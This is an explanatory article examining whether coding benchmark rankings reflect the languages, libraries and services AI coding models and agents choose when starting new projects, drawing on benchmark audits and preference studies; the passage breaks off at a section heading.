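# Whether benchmark rankings of AI coding models reflect the technologies they choose when setting up a new project

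## What do coding benchmarks measure, and what does a new project leave open?

A coding model is a large language model that writes software. Developers mostly run it inside a coding agent, a program that lets the model read files, execute commands, install packages and edit code over many steps. The harness is everything in that program except the model, including the system prompt, tools and permissions. Companies that release coding models publish their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems with a set way of judging each answer. Benchmark rankings order the models by these scores.

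Few of those problems resemble the start of a project. Suppose a user types "build an invoicing app" and doesn't say how. The app needs a programming language (TypeScript or Python, say), a framework to provide its basic structure (Next.js, Django), a database (PostgreSQL, SQLite), libraries for jobs such as producing PDF files, and somewhere to run. For login, card payments and email, the model can write the function itself or connect an outside service, such as the payments company Stripe. The user has specified none of these, so the model decides them all. A request like this is a project setup task, and the technologies that end up in the code are the model's technology choices. A model's default choice is the option it uses most often when neither the prompt nor existing code points to a particular one.

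These choices can affect an application's security. According to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), research on the security of AI-assisted programming has mostly dealt with agents in established codebases, where their job is reduced to filling in code. When people "vibe-code" an application, they describe what they want and leave the building to an agent. The agent then also decides on the architecture and on which parts of the system may trust which others, with little human review. Vulnerabilities can come from those decisions as well as from badly written code.

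### How tasks become a ranking

SWE-bench, whose design many later benchmarks have copied, takes its tasks from real projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) describes the steps. Each task starts from a base commit, the version of the code just before a human developer made some change. The agent receives that code and a written problem statement, and it produces a patch, a set of lines to add and remove. The benchmark software then runs prescribed tests, some of which failed on the base commit and some of which passed. The task counts as resolved if all of them pass with the patch applied. An agent that resolves 400 of 500 tasks has a pass rate of 80%, and the ranking orders agents by pass rate.

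The human developer's patch serves as a reference solution, though a different patch can pass the same tests. Shayanfar and colleagues note that "resolved" means only that the benchmark accepted the run. The project's maintainers might still reject the patch.

Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are done at a command line and range from compiling code to training models, has much the same structure. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) says each task has an instruction, a container that holds the working environment, a test suite and a reference solution.

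Strictly speaking, a coding benchmark ranks a model and its harness together. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the company Tessl, collected the Terminal-Bench entries for one model, Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 58.0% in Claude Code, the harness made by its developer, Anthropic, and 79.8% in another harness, ForgeCode. They note that gaps this large are comparable to those between model generations. "A model's rank" is therefore shorthand for the rank of a model in a particular harness, and it is safest to use when every model ran in the same one.

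### What a bug-fix task has already decided

SWE-bench Verified, the most familiar version of the benchmark, has 500 tasks from Python projects, including Django, scikit-learn, Sphinx, SymPy and Astropy (*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, 2026). When an agent fixes a bug in Django, most of the choices listed for the invoicing app are already settled. The language is Python, the framework is Django itself, and Django's maintainers have decided which databases it supports, which outside packages it relies on and which functions it supplies itself. Nobody will host the result. The agent has to find the fault and decide how to correct it. It could add a new package, but a bug report rarely gives a reason to.

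Benchmarks are this narrow because the more a task leaves open, the harder it is to grade automatically. An automated test calls specific functions, so their names and the inputs they accept must be fixed beforehand. SWE-bench takes its tests from the original developer's change, and Gorinova and colleagues argue that such grading is fair only if the task is specified so tightly that any agent would build the solution the way the original developer did. They consider this a defect, since real requests are seldom specified that tightly.

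Shayanfar and colleagues examined 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, three of them labelled as feature implementation. All three start from a repository with its technologies in place, and they also restrict what the agent writes. FEA-Bench gives the agent the names and signatures of the functions it has to write, FeatBench admits only changes to existing functions, and FeatureBench requires the agent to restore lines deleted from working code.

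### An audit of nine benchmarks

Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined nine benchmarks from the reports on three leading models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For each benchmark, they looked up the publication that introduced it and noted the quality it was meant to measure and the score used to represent that quality.

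| Benchmark | What the agent works on | Main scores | Quality measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 newly written tasks in 91 open-source repositories | Pass rate | Software engineering (stated) |
| FrontierCode | 150 tasks by the maintainers of 36 repositories | Pass rate; weighted rubric score | Coding (inferred) |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 tasks: questions about a codebase, test writing, refactoring | Pass rate; rubric-set pass rate | Software engineering (inferred) |
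| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 GitHub issues in nine programming languages | Pass rate | Software engineering (stated) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 tasks in JavaScript libraries, with images or video | Pass rate | Bug fixing (inferred) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories | Pass rate | Software development (inferred) |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 command-line tasks | Pass rate | Command-line use (inferred) |
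| Vibe Code Bench | 100 specifications for web applications | Workflow accuracy | Web development (inferred) |
| FrontierSWE | 34 tasks, from implementation to AI research | Not analysed | Not analysed |

This part of the audit excludes FrontierSWE because its introductory blog post gave too little information. Seven of the other eight benchmarks report a task pass rate. Only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual explicitly state the quality they measure. For the remaining six, one of the auditors had to infer it from how the makers presented their tasks. The label for SWE-bench Pro, for instance, is based on its makers' description of their tasks as truer to the complexity and variety of real software work.

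Vibe Code Bench is the only one of the nine benchmarks that asks for complete web applications, and it appears only in Google's report. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench are the only two that all three companies used.

A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly. Intelligence is the standard example, and "software engineering capability" is another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. In its account, a task stands in for a phenomenon, a metric scores the task, and the score is used to support a claim about the phenomenon. A weakness at any step undermines the claim. In its review of 445 language-model benchmarks, 78.2% of the articles defined the phenomenon but only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, so the problem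 is not specific to coding benchmarks.

The chain can fail through construct underrepresentation, which means that the tasks leave out part of what the construct covers. Berndt and colleagues write that a benchmark in which agents write good code that passes tests may be sound evidence of skill at implementation, but does not necessarily establish that the agent can understand requirements, design an architecture, review code or maintain a system. Choosing the technologies for an invoicing app falls more or less under architecture. That gap matters if someone reads the SWE-bench Pro ranking as an order of merit in software development, but not if they read it as the rate at which agents turn issue descriptions into patches that pass tests, because validity depends on the claim as much as on the test. The auditors say that they found possible threats to validity and did not show any benchmark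 to be invalid.

Underrepresentation is only part of the difficulty. A preference, meaning a stable tendency to choose one technology over workable alternatives, can't be measured with a pass rate, because a model that picks PostgreSQL nine times out of ten is not better or worse for that alone. The closest thing to a check on technology choice in the audit is an item in FrontierCode's rubric for following the codebase's conventions. That item rewards an agent for following decisions other people have made, whereas an empty project has no such decisions to follow.

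### Benchmarks that begin with a new application

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, contains 100 short specifications written in the voice of a non-technical user. One describes an app for finding and reserving parking, and another describes a tool for approving procurement requests. The agent gets up to five hours to build each app from scratch. A second AI system then operates the finished app in a browser, following written workflows such as signing up, posting a message and signing out. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, and an app's accuracy is the share of its workflows that pass. The model's score is the average accuracy over the 50 apps in the test set.

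The task resembles project setup, but the system prompt fixes much of the technology stack. Vals AI's leaderboard page, *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), states that reviewers made sure the specifications prescribed no stack, so that models could choose suitable frameworks and tools. This is true of the specifications, but the system prompt, which the paper reprints in full, requires React with Vite for the part of the app that runs in the browser and rules out Next.js or any other framework unless the specification asks for one. It also requires Tailwind for styling, Supabase (a hosted-database product that also handles login and file storage) for the backend, Stripe for payments and a test server called MailHog for email. Tran and colleagues explain that without a mandated stack, the apps were "too heterogeneous to evaluate consistently at scale".

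So for the invoicing app, nearly every item on the list, including whether to build or buy, would be settled before the model began. The model could still pick smaller libraries and decide whether the app needs a separate server.

The score depends on the stack only indirectly. The browser system checks visible behaviour without reading the code, so a model that used another framework despite the instructions would apparently lose nothing, provided the app started in the required way. However, of the failures that Tran and colleagues classified in apps that did start, 14.8% involved the app blocking something it should have allowed. The most common cause was wrongly configured row-level security, the database rules about who may see which records, which the prompt forbids switching off in Supabase. A high score therefore partly reflects skill with Supabase, and the paper lists the single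 stack among its limitations.

The best model in the paper scored 61.8%, but on November 11, 2026, Vals AI had Claude Fable 5.2 in first place with 93.77%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 92.39% and Gemini 4 Argon at 91.91%. Small differences in rank deserve little weight because the top ten are within five points of each other on a test of 50 apps, and because the harness again affects scores. GPT-5.5 scores 69.85% in OpenHands, which most entries use, and 58.19% in OpenAI's Codex.

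*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an open brief in one respect, because the agent starts with an incomplete request. It puts questions to a simulated client, then writes the software without further help. The 100 tasks are built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 in total payments. A task counts as passed only if the software passes every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, the most of the nine models tested, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed the fewest, at 39%.

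The rules here fix the interfaces (how to start the software, what goes in, what comes out) but prescribe no general stack and leave the internal implementation to the agent. Li and colleagues also ran their tests on alternative implementations that behaved the same way, and all of them passed, so the tests do not seem tied to one way of writing the program. But the agent begins with a starter project rather than an empty directory. The project supplies structure, a runtime environment and, in some tasks, a working baseline, so it is already written in some language and usually uses a framework. Li and colleagues also replaced client accounts and external deployment with local substitutes, which removes the choice of hosting and much of the choice between building a component and buying one.

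The information missing from SWE-Clar's tasks consists of facts that the client knows and the agent can get right or wrong, such as which cancellations earn a refund. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks with no access to the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given the complete requirements. But a user who asks for an invoicing app may have no opinion about the database, in which case the agent can't learn the right choice by asking.

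A third benchmark, *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), does leave the stack open. Agents build web and Android apps from design files, and in the main web condition the prompt tells the agent to pick its own stack and that it will not be graded on framework choice. *VISTA* also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prescribed stack for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, letting the agents choose the stack changed the score by +0.0006 when they had screenshots of the design (95% interval −0.0737 to +0.0751) and by +0.0200 when they also had files describing its structure (−0.0404 to +0.0877).

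There appears to be no effect, but the intervals are wide enough to include one that would reorder the three best web systems, which lie within 0.05 of one another. The prompt in the free condition also suggests Next.js or Remix for a busy dashboard and Next.js with Stripe for a shop, so the choice of a model that follows the suggestion doesn't reveal its default. The main results give each system's scores and token use, but not the stack it picked.

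### Two questions

Whether rankings "reflect" technology choices can mean two things, and they call for different evidence.

To test whether a model's benchmark rank predicts the technologies it chooses, a researcher has to compare models with each other. This requires benchmark scores for many models and a record of what each one used on the same project setup tasks. The researcher can then check whether high scorers choose differently from low scorers.

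To find out whether a model's choices on benchmark tasks predict its choices on new projects, a researcher has to compare the languages and libraries in the code that the same model writes for each. This comparison does not use benchmark scores.

A model's benchmark rank and the code it writes on benchmark tasks may not predict its technology choices equally well. If every model used React on both benchmark tasks and new projects, rank would not predict choice at all, while the benchmark code would predict it perfectly. If stronger models chose newer frameworks for new projects, but all models used whatever the repository already contained when fixing bugs, rank would predict choice even though the benchmark code would not.

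The second question is also hard to study with tasks like fixing a Django bug, which leave the model hardly any technologies to choose. Short, self-contained problems that don't specify a language or a library work better because the model has to choose one.

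## Do the same models choose differently on benchmark tasks and on new projects?

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on short benchmark tasks that left the library or programming language open, and on requests for the first code of a new project.

The eight models were GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and four models whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 Coder and DeepSeek LLM. These versions date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't describe the models people use now. Each model received one message, with no system prompt, and returned one reply, without installing or running anything as a coding agent would.

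Twist and colleagues extracted the choices from the models' replies automatically. They took the language from the label the model put at the top of a code block, and the Python libraries from the import statements, so a library counts even if the rest of the code never calls it.

### Libraries on benchmark tasks

The library tasks came from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python problems with reference solutions. Many of the solutions use external libraries, which do not come with Python. Twist and colleagues dropped every problem whose description mentioned an external library used in its solution, which left 525. One of these is to store a list of random integers under each given letter, then calculate the mean of each list. Every model answered every problem three times.

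All eight models relied most on the same three libraries: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. Each model used between 32 and 39 distinct libraries over the 525 tasks, about as many as the 34 in the reference solutions. The count is therefore weak evidence that the models chose from a narrow range of libraries, although Twist and colleagues call it surprisingly low given that more than 7,000 Python libraries passed 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

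The figures for NumPy are better evidence. Twist and colleagues report that the models used NumPy on 192 (63%) of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use it. This count must pool all eight models, including a task if any of them imported NumPy, because no single model did so on more than 165 of the 305. The paper also reports that up to 45% of NumPy use departed from the reference solution. This percentage is calculated separately for each model, as a share of the tasks on which it imported NumPy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, imported NumPy on 340 tasks, and 152 of those (45%) had a reference solution that did not use it. Across the eight models, the share ranges from 35% to 45%.

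The comparison can't show whether the extra use of NumPy was unnecessary, because a reference solution is only one workable answer and because the model was told in the prompt to "choose, import and use at least one external library". Python's standard library, which comes with the language, can already calculate the mean of a list of integers, but a model that used it for the task above would still have had to import an external library to follow the instruction.

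Twist and colleagues checked how much this instruction mattered by repeating the tasks with GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Coder under three milder prompts. One made an external library optional, another didn't mention libraries, and the third asked for only the standard library unless an external one was strictly necessary. The first two prompts did not substantially reduce the use of the most common libraries, and in some cases increased it. Only the third clearly reduced their use, and the models still chose from the same set when they imported an external library. For these two models, the preference for NumPy and pandas therefore does not seem to come from the original wording.

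### Libraries in new projects

For new projects, Twist and colleagues wrote five one-sentence requests for "the initial python code" of a database layer, a neural network, a distributed computing project, a web scraper with analysis and a backend web server. The prompts did not require an external library. Each model answered each prompt 100 times.

The database request was for an ORM, or object-relational mapper, which lets a program handle database records as ordinary objects in its own language. Several Python libraries provide one, including Django, peewee and Pony, but every model used SQLAlchemy in at least 99 of its 100 responses. All 800 web scrapers used Requests to fetch pages and BeautifulSoup to read them.

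For the web server, the models used Flask, a framework from 2010, in 88% of responses on average, and FastAPI, from 2018, in 9%. Twist and colleagues highlight this pair because FastAPI had been gaining stars, the bookmarks that users give to projects on GitHub, much faster than Flask. That doesn't make Flask a bad choice. Six of the eight models used Flask in at least 98 responses, but Claude 3.5 Haiku used it in 69 and FastAPI in 23, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask, in 48 responses compared with 39. The models also differed on the neural network. Sonnet always used PyTorch, while Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek always used TensorFlow and Mistral always used Keras.

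A share of 99% looks extreme only if one expects the choices to be spread out, and there is seldom reason to. The plan for a later study of coding agents, *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), rules out testing library choices against an even spread, because the candidates are rarely all equally suitable. The researchers plan instead to report the most common library's share, and whether the same library comes first in both coding agents and both programming languages they test.

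No one could have predicted most of these project choices from the benchmark tasks, because the tasks called for different kinds of library. The eight libraries that the models used most on BigCodeBench include no web framework and no ORM, so the 525 tasks provide almost no information about whether the models would choose Flask or SQLAlchemy.

NumPy does appear in both settings, but the order of the two models reverses. On benchmark tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo used it on 122 tasks whose reference solution did not, and Mistral on 94. In the distributed computing project, GPT-3.5 Turbo imported it in 6 of 100 responses and Mistral in all 100. This is one library in one project, so the reversal may not generalise. Twist and colleagues see the same overuse of data science libraries in both settings. That seems fair for NumPy in distributed computing, but another of their examples, Qwen importing TensorFlow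 for the database project, comes from one response in 100.

### Programming languages

The language experiment used six benchmark datasets. Multi-HumanEval and MBXP contain basic exercises, AixBench and CoNaLa contain problems taken from working programmers' code and questions, and APPS and CodeContests contain programming competition problems. Twist and colleagues removed tasks that mentioned a language and sampled 200 from each of the larger datasets, leaving 1,089 tasks. Each model again had three attempts at each task.

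Each model used Python at least once on between 90% and 97% of the tasks. The exception to this pattern was AixBench, a benchmark built from comments on Java code. On AixBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java for 54% of tasks and Python for 39%, and Haiku used Java slightly more often than Python. The task descriptions did not name a language, but their phrasing or subject evidently suggested Java.

The new projects were jobs that Twist and colleagues consider a poor fit for Python:

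- a web server that handles many requests at once
- an application with a graphical interface that runs on several operating systems
- a trading platform with very short delays
- a library for processing tasks in parallel
- a command-line program for system-level work

They argue that for computationally heavy work of this kind, programmers generally prefer compiled languages such as C, C++ and Rust, which run faster and give more control over memory.

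Each of the eight models wrote each of the five projects 100 times, which makes 40 model-project pairs and 4,000 responses. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 pairs, or 58%. JavaScript was the most used in 8, and no response used Rust.

The table puts each model's use of Python on benchmark tasks next to the language it used most for three of the projects.

| Model | Benchmark tasks with a Python answer | Web server | Trading platform | System-level program |
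|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96.8% | JavaScript, 73% | Python, 100% | Python, 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.1% | JavaScript, 99% | Python, 96% | C, 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.8% | JavaScript, 100% | Java, 63% | C and Python, 50% each |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.0% | Python, 100% | Python, 100% | Python, 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.1% | Go, 100% | Python, 100% | Python, 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 94.9% | Python, 100% | Python, 100% | C, 100% |
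| DeepSeek LLM | 96.1% | JavaScript, 94% | Python, 100% | C++, 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.1% | JavaScript, 100% | Python, 53% | C++, 51% |

The models' benchmark figures are nearly identical and poorly predict which languages they chose for the projects in the table. Llama and DeepSeek have the same benchmark figure, but Llama wrote the web server in Go and the system-level program in Python, while DeepSeek used JavaScript for the server and C++ for the system-level program. The two Claude models used Python least on benchmark tasks, but on these projects Sonnet mostly used other languages and Haiku used only Python.

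Some of the defaults were also less stable than a share of 100% suggests. Twist and colleagues reran the five projects with GPT-4o mini and Qwen at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperatures made GPT-4o mini's choices a little more varied but had no clear effect on Qwen's. In the main experiment, Qwen wrote the parallel-processing library in C++ all 100 times, but in the reruns it chose Python most often at every temperature, in 56% to 69% of responses. The main experiment's temperature of 0.7 lies between two of those used in the reruns, so temperature is very unlikely to be the reason. The discrepancy, which the paper does not explain, suggests that 100 responses from one session of testing can overstate how settled a default is.

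### Why the drop from 90–97% to 58% is not a measure of openness

The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that the models used Python a third less often when they had a whole project to plan. The benchmark figure is the share of tasks for which at least one of three answers was in Python. The project figure is the share of model-project pairs in which Python was the most common language.

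The benchmark and project figures can differ widely even when a model treats both kinds of request the same way. Suppose a model writes Python in 60% of its responses to any request and JavaScript in the other 40%. The chance that three independent answers contain no Python is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so its benchmark figure would be about 94%. Over 100 responses to a project request, Python would almost certainly be the most common language, and its project figure would be 100%. If the model instead wrote Python 40% of the time, the benchmark figure would fall only to 78%, but the project figure would drop to roughly zero.

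Measuring both settings on the same scale, such as the percentage of all responses written in Python, would solve this problem but leave a harder one. The projects differ from the benchmark tasks in their requirements as well as in how much they leave the model to decide. Most of the benchmark tasks are small exercises for which Python is adequate, whereas Twist and colleagues chose the projects because Python suits them badly. If a model uses Python less often for a trading platform than for a string-handling exercise, the reason may be the need for speed, which might have had the same effect in a benchmark task.

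To isolate the effect of openness, a researcher would have to keep the job the same and vary only how much the request specifies. For example, the job could be a program that reads a web server's log and reports the busiest hours. The closed request would specify the command that starts the program, the log format and the exact output, so that automated tests can grade it. The open request would ask only for the first code of a tool that finds the busiest hours in a server log. Neither would name a language, and the closed one should also avoid function names, since their naming style can hint at Python or Java. The researcher would give both requests to the same model many times under the same settings and compare the share of responses in each language.

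A researcher could separate the effect of openness from that of the job's demands by adding a second pair of requests, identical to the first except for a line saying that the tool must process millions of log entries per second. If Python's share is lower in the open version than in the closed one in both pairs, openness matters. If its share falls only when the line is added, the models are responding to the performance requirement. For libraries, the researcher would also have to give the same instruction about external packages in the open and closed versions, which Twist and colleagues did not do.

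*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) uses this kind of one-factor design to study a different influence, a project's existing code. For openness itself, the experiment by Twist and colleagues supports a more limited conclusion, that models which made almost the same programming language choices on benchmark tasks made visibly different ones on a handful of demanding new projects.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

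Twist and colleagues also compared the models' choices with one another, and each model's choices with its own advice. For both comparisons, they ranked the technologies and calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which measures how similar two rankings are on a scale from −1 to 1.

The calculation goes through every possible pair of items. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item of the two ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With *n* items, *C* concordant pairs and *D* discordant pairs, and no ties, the formula is

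$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and a value near 0 means agreements and disagreements are about equal in number.

Suppose a model recommends C++, Java, Rust and Python for a job, in that order, but uses Python most in its code, followed by C++, Java and Rust. The four languages make six pairs. The three pairs without Python keep their order, so they are concordant, and the three with Python are discordant because it moves from last place to first. Kendall's τ is therefore (3 − 3) / 6 = 0, even though the language the model uses most is the one it ranked last.

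Ties complicate this, and they are common here, because a model that has one strong default leaves most of the alternatives unused. Twist and colleagues placed all the unused items joint last and used a variant called τ-b, which adjusts for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

*N* is the total number of pairs, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second rankings. If the model in the example writes only Python, then C++, Java and Rust tie for last place in its code. That leaves no concordant pairs, three discordant pairs and three pairs tied in the second ranking, so τ-b is −3 / √(6 × 3), or about −0.71.

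Models agreed moderately with each other on benchmark tasks. The median coefficient over all pairs of models was 0.54 for languages and 0.53 for libraries, and nearly all the coefficients were statistically significant. On new projects, only 16% of the coefficients were significant, and another 13% were undefined because both models had made the same single choice every time. This contrast is consistent with the differences in the table, but so few results were significant partly because the lists were short. With four items and no ties, two random orderings have an 8.3% chance of matching perfectly or being exact opposites, so even perfect agreement would not be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

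### What the models recommended and what they used

If benchmark tasks are a poor guide to a model's defaults, a developer might ask the model which technology it would choose. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their actions show, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. In a similar comparison, Twist and colleagues asked each model three times to rank the best Python libraries or languages for each project. They averaged the ranks and compared them with the technologies in the code.

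For libraries, 9 of the 40 coefficients were significant, with values from 0.41 to 0.73, and Twist and colleagues conclude that consistency was very low. Their published lists suggest that the models were more consistent than that. All eight models put SQLAlchemy at the top of their database recommendations and used it in at least 99% of their code. For the web server, seven of the eight used their own first recommendation most, while Haiku recommended FastAPI but mainly used Flask. Yet neither project had a significant coefficient, because once a model has settled on a single library, almost everything else on its list ties for last place, leaving very few untied pairs for calculating τ-b. There were also real mismatches. Sonnet, for example, recommended TensorFlow first for the neural network but always used PyTorch.

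For languages, none of the coefficients was significant, and the direct comparison is consistent with that. The language a model recommended first was the one it used most in only 7 of 40 model-project pairs. For the trading platform, seven models recommended C++ first and Llama recommended Rust. Sonnet then wrote it mostly in Java, and the other seven models wrote it mostly in Python. Rust was the first recommendation in 6 of the 40 pairs, but no model ever used it.

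The coefficient can also overstate agreement, as it does in GPT-4o mini's web server results. The model recommended twelve languages, ranking Go first, JavaScript third and Python eighth, but it used JavaScript in 73% of responses, Python in 28% and Go in only 2%. The τ-b is still mildly positive, at about 0.3, largely because Go and JavaScript rank above most of the languages that the model never used.

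The gap is probably wider for languages than for libraries because Twist and colleagues chose projects for which an informed adviser would not recommend Python. A model with a strong Python default was therefore bound to contradict good advice. On projects that suit Python, advice and code might well agree. The two requests also differ slightly in meaning, since "the best language" for a trading platform may be the best one for the finished system, while "the initial code" could be a quick prototype. Twist and colleagues claim that a model's advice is a weak signal of the code it will write, but they don't claim to have found the mechanism.

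Newer models show a similar mismatch in coding style. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues compiled 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solve the same problem but differ in commenting, complexity, modularity or readability. They asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and, in a separate session, between the two snippets. The two choices matched in 25% of cases for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash.

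Random choices would match stated preferences about half the time, so these models picked the opposite of what they had said more often than not. Some choices were also unstable. When Mokhova and colleagues swapped the order of the two options, GPT-5 mini chose the same option in 63% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 35%. The models were judging finished snippets, and none of the choices concerned a language or a library. The experiment is therefore evidence that stated preferences can be unreliable in later models too, but it provides little evidence of how often they would fail to predict a technology choice.

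### Asking the model to consider the language first

Twist and colleagues tried to close the gap in language choice by adding a sentence to the project prompts. They tested three alternatives on GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Coder: an instruction to think step by step about which language to use and why, one to double-check the reasoning about the language before writing code, and one to list the best languages in order and use the list to inform the choice.

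Across two models, five projects and three modified prompts, the model's original top recommendation was its most used language in 23 of 30 cases, compared with 3 of 10 with the unmodified prompts. For the trading platform, GPT-4o mini had used Python every time with the unmodified prompt. It now used C++ in 88% of responses after thinking step by step, 66% after double-checking and 100% after making a list. It also used Rust for more than half of its parallel-processing libraries under every modified prompt. The models could evidently write in these languages, so the absence of Rust in the main experiment reflected a default more than an inability.

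The added sentences did not always make the models' code match their advice. GPT-4o mini had recommended C++ for the parallel-processing library, so its new preference for Rust still differed from its advice. Qwen had recommended C# for the graphical application but continued to write it in Dart in at least 81% of responses. Qwen had also recommended C++ for parallel processing, but its use of C++ fell from 100% of responses to between 42% and 66%.

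A user who doesn't name a language is unlikely to add a sentence about choosing one, so these prompts show what a model chooses on reflection rather than by default. The older results also may not hold for later models, because many of those reason at length before answering without being asked to, and in this small test a little reasoning was enough to change the choice for the trading platform from Python to C++.

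## What do coding agents install when the user names no technology?

The models in those experiments could only reply with text, but a coding agent can install the tools it chooses. In 2026, several researchers placed agents in small software projects, made requests such as "add user authentication" without naming a tool, and recorded which tools the agents picked. Most of this work comes from companies that sell services to the tools' makers.

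Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, ran Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They wrote 100 prompts, with five wordings for each of 20 categories such as databases, payments and email. Each model answered each prompt three times in every project the prompt suited. The researchers restored the project's files after each answer and collected 2,430 responses in total.

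Ong and Vikati published the study in February through their company, Amplifying. On its website, Amplifying (2026) offers to measure when agents choose a client's product and to recommend improvements. The report calls Claude Code a "new gatekeeper" for tool makers, a claim that also gives them a reason to buy Amplifying's services. The raw responses and analysis code are on GitHub, so anyone can check the counts.

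### What the projects had already settled

Claude Code began each task in one of four starter repositories:

- a project management application in TypeScript and Next.js
- a data processing service in Python and FastAPI
- an invoice management application in TypeScript and React, with no server
- a command-line deployment tool in TypeScript and Node.js

The language and framework were therefore fixed before the first prompt. The study can't show whether Claude Code would build an invoicing app in React or Django, but it covers most of the other items on the list, including the database, login, payments, email and hosting.

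The existing code also determined the choice in some nominally open categories. For the API layer in the Python project, all three models always picked FastAPI, which the project already used. Ong and Vikati call picks like this tautological. In other categories, the framework narrowed the options. For hosting in the Next.js and React projects, the models always picked Vercel, whose team builds Next.js, but in the Python project they picked Railway in 82% of cases. For login, they used NextAuth.js in 91% of cases in the Next.js project and always wrote their own code in the Python one.

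### How the researchers identified a choice

A separate instance of Claude Code read each response and named the main tool in it. It identified a tool in 2,073 responses (85%). In more than half of the other 357, Claude Code had asked a clarifying question or requested permission instead of choosing. Ong and Vikati checked 50 extractions by hand and judged about 85% of them accurate. Roughly one in seven of the recorded tools may be wrong, and the published confidence intervals don't account for this error.

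The paper reports recording what Claude Code installed, but it extracted this information from Claude Code's written responses. The prompts also mix instructions ("add user authentication") with questions ("i need a database, what should i use"). The results therefore combine technology choices with stated recommendations, and the two often disagreed in the older models.

How tools are extracted from the responses can change the results considerably. For the March follow-up *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) first used pattern matching to find the tools in 1,470 responses, and a spot check found it about 90% accurate. A manual review of all the responses then changed the main tool in 224 of them, or 15%.

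### Strong and weak defaults

In February, the picks were most concentrated in CI/CD, the automation that tests and releases code whenever someone changes it. GitHub Actions accounted for 152 of the 162 picks there (94%). Stripe accounted for 64 of 70 payment picks (91%), and shadcn/ui, a collection of ready-made interface components, for 64 of 71 picks in its category (90%). PostgreSQL led the databases with only 58%, and no option for real-time updates exceeded 21%.

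The models evidently had information about many of the tools they passed over. Redux, a long-established library for managing an application's state, was mentioned but not recommended in 23 responses and was never the main pick. Jest, a testing tool, was the main pick in 4% of testing responses, but 31 testing responses named it as the alternative.

Rewording a request changed the answer mainly where no tool was dominant. On average, 76% of the wordings in a category led to the same top tool. All five wordings led to the same top tool in six categories, including payments and databases, but no more than two did in five others, including caching and file storage. Some of this variation is random, because repeating an identical prompt three times with the same model and project gave the same tool every time in only 73% of cases.

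### Did the three models agree?

Ong and Vikati report that the three models had the same top tool in 18 of 20 categories when JavaScript and Python projects are considered separately. Agreement is lower in their tables for the four individual projects, where the models shared a top tool in 38 of the 54 combinations of project and applicable category (70%).

The report's most striking result is one of the disagreements, over the ORM (database library) in the Next.js project. Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma in 79% of cases and Drizzle in 21%. Opus 4.5 picked Drizzle in 60%, and Opus 4.6 picked it every time. Both libraries work in the same language and framework, so this is a real difference between the models, but the count of 18 in 20 does not reflect it.

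Each of those percentages comes from at most 15 responses, but a fall from 79% to zero is hard to attribute to chance. The pattern also held in July, when Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Fable Actually Chooses*, reran the February prompts on the same projects with a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. The model picked Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once.

The February report attributes the shift to more recent training data, since Prisma dates from 2019 and Drizzle from 2022. But a later cutoff can't be the reason, because the July report gives August 2025 as the training cutoff for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have trained the models on different mixtures of data up to that date, or changed the later stages of their training.

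### Why do agents write their own code?
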